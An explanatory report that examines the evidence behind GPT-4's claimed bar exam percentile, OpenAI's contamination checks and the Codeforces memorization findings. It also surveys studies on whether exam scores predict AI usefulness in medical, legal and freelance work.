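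The 15th percentile for the written half is less reliable. To calculate it, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed. But states generally set no minimum score for each half, so some of those people passed because they did well enough on the multiple-choice half. Martínez himself calls the assumption implausible, though he expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out.

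### Which group is the right one?

Martínez told a New York State Bar Association class that he prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with candidates who passed if the aim is to compare it with lawyers (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed answers a narrower question than the one raised by OpenAI's claim, since "test-takers" would normally mean everyone who sits the exam, including those who fail. Even so, pooling the Illinois February and July candidates would put GPT-4 somewhere between the 68th and 89th percentiles, and nearer the 68th because more people sit the exam in July.

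Candidates gain little by scoring above the bar exam's pass mark, so a high percentile on it may mean less than one on the law school admission test, where every extra point can help an applicant. Martínez compared bar candidates to people who must run a seven-minute mile to pass a military fitness test and have little reason to train for a faster one. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 88th percentile on the law school admission test.

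### The researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the new estimate when Martínez first posted it in May 2023. They told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had set back law students' learning. They also planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of the paper, which lists Martínez's critique in its references.

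Neither reason justifies using February candidates. The July chart that produced the 68th percentile is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Stricter essay grading could explain only part of the gap. GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile on the July chart. It scored 158 on the MBE, so it would have needed about 162 on the written half. By the researchers' conversion, that requires an average of about 4.9 out of 6 on the essays and tasks, instead of the 4.2 it received.

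OpenAI has not explained the figure. It declined to comment for Tech Brew's article *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*, and a spokesperson referred Live Science to an appendix of the technical report. The relevant line names Casetext and CodeX, Stanford's legal technology center, as having run the exam but gives no source for the percentile.

### Repeating the multiple-choice half

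Martínez also tested whether GPT-4's MBE score could be replicated. He gave it the official questions using both of the original prompts and five temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is. He ran each combination five times, for 50 runs compared with the original 18. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. Temperature made no significant difference.

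The prompt made more difference when Martínez tested a wider range of prompts. With only "Please answer the following question" before each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right. When he told it that it was taking the bar exam, specified a format and included sample questions with worked answers, it got 79.5%. Martínez converts those results to about 150 and 164 points. If the written half stays at 140, the total ranges from 290 to 304, or from about the 53rd to the 68th percentile of first-time test-takers, so even the best prompt leaves GPT-4 far from the top 10%.

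Martínez did not repeat the written half, so Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* wrongly reported that he had replicated the full score of 297.

### Who graded the essays

Bar examiners follow a strict procedure for grading written answers. Graders receive training and a detailed guide to the issues each answer should cover. Before official grading starts, they mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare results until they give similar essays the same mark.

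In the GPT-4 study, two of the four authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, discussed each answer and agreed on a mark. They had no official rubric and reported no training in bar grading. Unlike the Minnesota professors, they knew which answers came from a machine. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland had published from real candidates. Maryland's examiners say these are neither average nor necessarily perfect and do not publish their marks, so it is hard to say what mark an equally good answer deserves.

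The researchers also gave GPT-4 each essay's sub-questions one at a time, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. This probably helped GPT-4, since it could address one issue at a time.

As a check, they showed some answers to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. The draft, as Martínez quotes it, called these answers "blinded samples". The published version calls them "selected samples" and does not mention blinding in its account of the check. The outside reviewers saw only part of the work and, as far as the study reports, also had no official rubric.

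Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, and say they tried to grade conservatively. They did give weaker answers lower marks. GPT-4 got 5.0 for Evidence but only 3.5 for Civil Procedure, where it got a question about federal court jurisdiction wrong. It also made mistakes in dividing the assets of an invalid trust and in applying the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law.

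Martínez suspects that the researchers graded GPT-4's written answers too generously, partly because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on three other exams that involve writing, two in English and one for graduate school admission. On the written half of the bar exam, the researchers gave GPT-4 140 points and ChatGPT only 97. This comparison is weak evidence of generous grading, because bar essays mainly test whether a candidate knows the law and can apply it, while English exams test literary analysis and style. The researchers put all of GPT-4's answers online, so trained bar graders could settle the question by marking them alongside real candidates' essays.

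A small error would change the ranking considerably. Martínez calculates that losing nine points on the essays would drop GPT-4 to the 24th percentile of first-time test takers. That figure fits only the written half of the exam. The total score would fall to 289, which on his distribution is still slightly above the average for first-time test takers.

### Why GPT-4 probably passed

GPT-4 scored 158 on the MBE, so it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270. By the researchers' conversion, 112 is an average of about 3.4 out of 6, so GPT-4 would have failed only if they had overmarked its eight written answers by about 0.8 points each. Even if that conversion is wrong, its answers would have to be in roughly the bottom 4% of first-time test-takers for it to fail, since that is where Martínez's estimates place a scaled score of 112.

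Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. Even with the 150 points it earned using the simplest prompt, GPT-4 would need only 120 on the written half to pass. The remaining doubt is whether GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. OpenAI checked and reported that it had not.

### Newer models

Later researchers have continued to use the multiple-choice half, which is easy to grade because it has an answer key. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports how Meta's Llama models did on MBE questions before and after extra training. For GPT-4, it gives both the original claim and Martínez's lower percentiles.

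The closest evidence on essays comes from the Maryland law finals, where o3 and GPT-5.5 received mostly A-range grades. Models that write law exams this well would probably score above GPT-4's 140 on the written half of the bar exam. But the professors graded on their own courses' curves, so the grades cannot be converted into bar exam points or a percentile.

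## Whether the models had seen the questions, and whether exam scores predict professional work

If GPT-4's training data included the bar exam questions, its score of 298 partly measures recall. Even if every question was new to it, passing the exam might not show that it could do a lawyer's work.

### OpenAI's search for copied questions

To check for contamination, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for pieces of each exam question. It removed all spaces and symbols, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of them appeared in the training text, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the exam score without the flagged questions.

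This method finds exact copies but can miss a copy with different names and numbers. Suppose an exam includes this invented question:

> On June 8, Clark offered to sell Davis 25 pumps for $6,200. On June 11, Davis mailed an acceptance. On June 12, before the letter arrived, Clark phoned Davis to withdraw the offer. Is there a contract?

Suppose the training text has the same question about Adams, Baker and 40 desks, with a different price and dates in May. The answer to both versions is yes, because a mailed acceptance generally takes effect when it is sent. But the longest run of characters they share is "towithdrawtheofferIsthereacontract", which is 34 characters long. No 50-character string can match, so the check would treat the exam question as new.

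The check can also miss a partial copy. If 30% of a question's possible strings appear in the training text, the chance that none of three randomly chosen strings appears there is about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss a match because of small differences. It also did not check the much smaller set of data from the later stage of training, which it thought was unlikely to contain any particular question. The search can also produce false positives because it does not compare answers, so it can flag a question that appeared in training without its solution.

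| Exam | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 39% | 163 (about 88th percentile) | 169 (about 97th percentile) |
| Graduate Record Examination (GRE), quantitative | 35% | 163 of 170 | 165 of 170 |
| GRE, writing | 100% | 4 of 6 | No questions left |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 19% | 75% | 75% |

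OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results overall. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged multiple-choice questions right and 84% of the others. Memorized answers would have produced the opposite pattern, so this is good evidence that exact copies did not raise the score. It is weaker evidence about reworded copies, because the search would have left those among the unflagged questions.

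It is unclear what OpenAI counted to get 0% for the bar exam, because its detailed table lists the exam as having 400 questions, but 400 is the maximum score.

The dates are better evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the questions for the written half of the bar exam than for the multiple-choice half. The written questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam, which could include questions written years before it was published.

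### The Codeforces evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called OpenAI's method "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suggested comparing questions by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so that reworded copies would still count as similar. They conceded that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

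Their main evidence that GPT-4 had memorized test material came from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Horace He, a software engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard for GPT-4, the chance that its ten correct solutions would all be to the older problems is about 1 in 185,000.

The recent problems could have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 but none from after September 12. The training cutoff is a much more likely explanation than a sudden jump in difficulty that week. GPT-4 had no internet access, but when they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

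This memorization did not inflate OpenAI's own Codeforces result, which came from recent contests and put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that most of the other exams were publicly available and could not easily be split by date. They made an exception for the bar exam, reasoning in a footnote that the involvement of Casetext and CodeX implied a fresh test. They are probably right, at least about the written half.

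### Medical questions behind a paywall

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), four researchers from Microsoft and one from OpenAI, tried to avoid the problem by using official medical practice questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, they tested GPT-4 on 2,173 USMLE self-assessment questions and on the 376 sample questions that Kung's team had started from. They restricted the model's output to the answer letters, so it could not give an indeterminate answer.

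With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both sets, while GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and 58.8%. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 83.8% and 84.3%. All the scores include questions with pictures, which the tested version could not process.

Nori and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the questions because they were behind a paywall, but the sample questions were free online. The best argument that GPT-4 had not seen those is their release date, as it was for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored nearly the same on both sets, which suggests that free access to the sample questions did not matter much.

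Nori and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce known questions by prompting it to generate them and measuring how closely its output matched the originals. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading comprehension questions, GPT-4 reproduced questions with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the medical questions, it never reached 50% overlap. They caution that failure to reproduce a question does not prove the model never saw it.

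Memorized copies of the questions therefore probably do not explain most of GPT-4's medical score. But a model trained on thousands of similar questions can do well on a new one.

### What a licensing exam assumes

A licensing exam tests a small part of what a professional needs to know and do. Its construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it is assumed to measure, depends partly on who takes it. Most candidates have spent years in medical or law school, and the license requires that training as well as the exam. Someone who can answer written questions about chest pain has usually also examined patients, so the score can indicate skills that the exam doesn't test directly.

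A language model may have the knowledge an exam tests without the other skills that professional work requires. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the linguist Emily Bender, argue that exams designed for people lack construct validity for models, meaning that they don't measure in models what they are meant to measure. They add that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasize subject knowledge, which is a strength of language models.

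In the study by Nori and colleagues, GPT-4 got about 70% of the picture questions right in the self-assessments and 80% in the sample exam without seeing the pictures. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn after late meals and referred to a photograph of his esophagus. An examiner might take a correct answer as a sign that the candidate could interpret the photograph, but the written history was enough to identify the cause.

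### Removing the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models depend on familiar patterns. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The researchers asked six models to answer both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

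All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest drop, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Two reasoning models also fell, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning was the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned should have scored the same. But the altered question is also harder because a candidate can often answer a medical question by choosing the best of several imperfect options, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires enough confidence to reject them all. Doctors might do worse on it too, but the study did not test any. The results show that the original scores overstated how well these models handled a small change, but not how much of the drop was due to weak reasoning.

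### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model can also answer correctly on its own and still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

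The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

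People not assigned a chatbot were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants often didn't include it in their final answer. The models' advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

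Bean and colleagues then compared these results with the same models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted how the real participants did.

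The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them differently. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But however good the model is, a USMLE question includes the relevant history, while a patient has to work out what to mention.

### Law students with AI assistance

Results for legal work are more favorable, particularly when the software has the full documents and the user can check its answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases from Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the company because the person it sued did not respond. Court staff are supposed to check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements, but have only about four minutes per case.

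The researchers trained 66 law students to do the review and randomly gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant recommended an answer for each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the case file. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers treated the majority answer of three trained annotators as correct.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose most, from 78% to 88%, on whether the company had documented the last payment and sued in time. The assistant alone scored 87% on that requirement. On six of the seven requirements, students using it did slightly better than it did alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

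Worledge and colleagues note that court staff have more experience than these students and less time per case, so the gains might differ in court. Still, the law students had two advantages over the participants in the medical study that do not depend on how well the model does on an exam. They did not have to decide which facts to tell the model, and they had the evidence in front of them when it gave a recommendation.

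Earlier trials also show that exam results are only loosely connected to useful work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4, which had probably passed the bar exam. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found larger benefits with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before answering. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool. Students did better work with AI on four of the six tasks, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. The tools also raised productivity on five of the six, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

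Better models do not help every user equally. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial with about 100 law students, in which those using AI improved their summaries of legal sources by 50% to 70%. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse.

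### Weaknesses that newer models have overcome

Some criticisms from 2023 were about the models of the time. GPT-3.5 answered Mitchell's reworded question incorrectly, GPT-4 could not solve recent Codeforces problems, and the first medical studies left out questions with pictures.

Questions with images are no longer much of an obstacle. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. Gemini got 96.1% on the questions with images, but the other three did significantly worse on them than on text-only questions. The models may have seen the 2019 questions in training.

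The best evidence that newer models can solve unfamiliar problems comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. Many were calculations from published papers, altered so that the published answer was useless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 46 right without internet access. With access, it got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. In several cases where the researchers first marked its answer wrong, the experts found the mistake in their own solutions.

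One problem required adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while GPT-6 Astra solved the problem. Weaker models still make the kind of mistake Mitchell looked for, but language models in general are no longer limited by it.

Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leakage, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. They also ran each model only once on each version of the test. Neither caveat makes memorization a likely explanation for 49 out of 50. Bedi and colleagues found drops in older models, all available by April 2025, so those drops are not a reliable guide to current models.

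### Limits of the exams themselves

Contamination remains a problem even with better models, so a fair test still needs new or private questions. The sample questions that were new to GPT-3.5 in 2022 have now been online for years, and a high score on them from a 2026 model is weaker evidence than the same score would have been then.

Better scores don't make an exam more like the job either. TheoPhysEval's problems are far harder than those on a licensing exam, but each still has a defined task and an answer that graders can check. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first find a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation, and the team found current models weaker at this. A bar exam percentile has the same limitation, whether the correct figure is OpenAI's or one of Martínez's, because it only compares GPT-4 with people answering the same prepared questions.

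Models do less well on tests of actual work than on exams. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from only one organization, and work that fell short of its standard may still have been useful.

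The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare a model's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, scored the 16.1% on 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its score would be 14.6%.

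Models are therefore improving quickly at paid work as well as at exams, but from a much lower level. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on tests of paid work to track practical usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.
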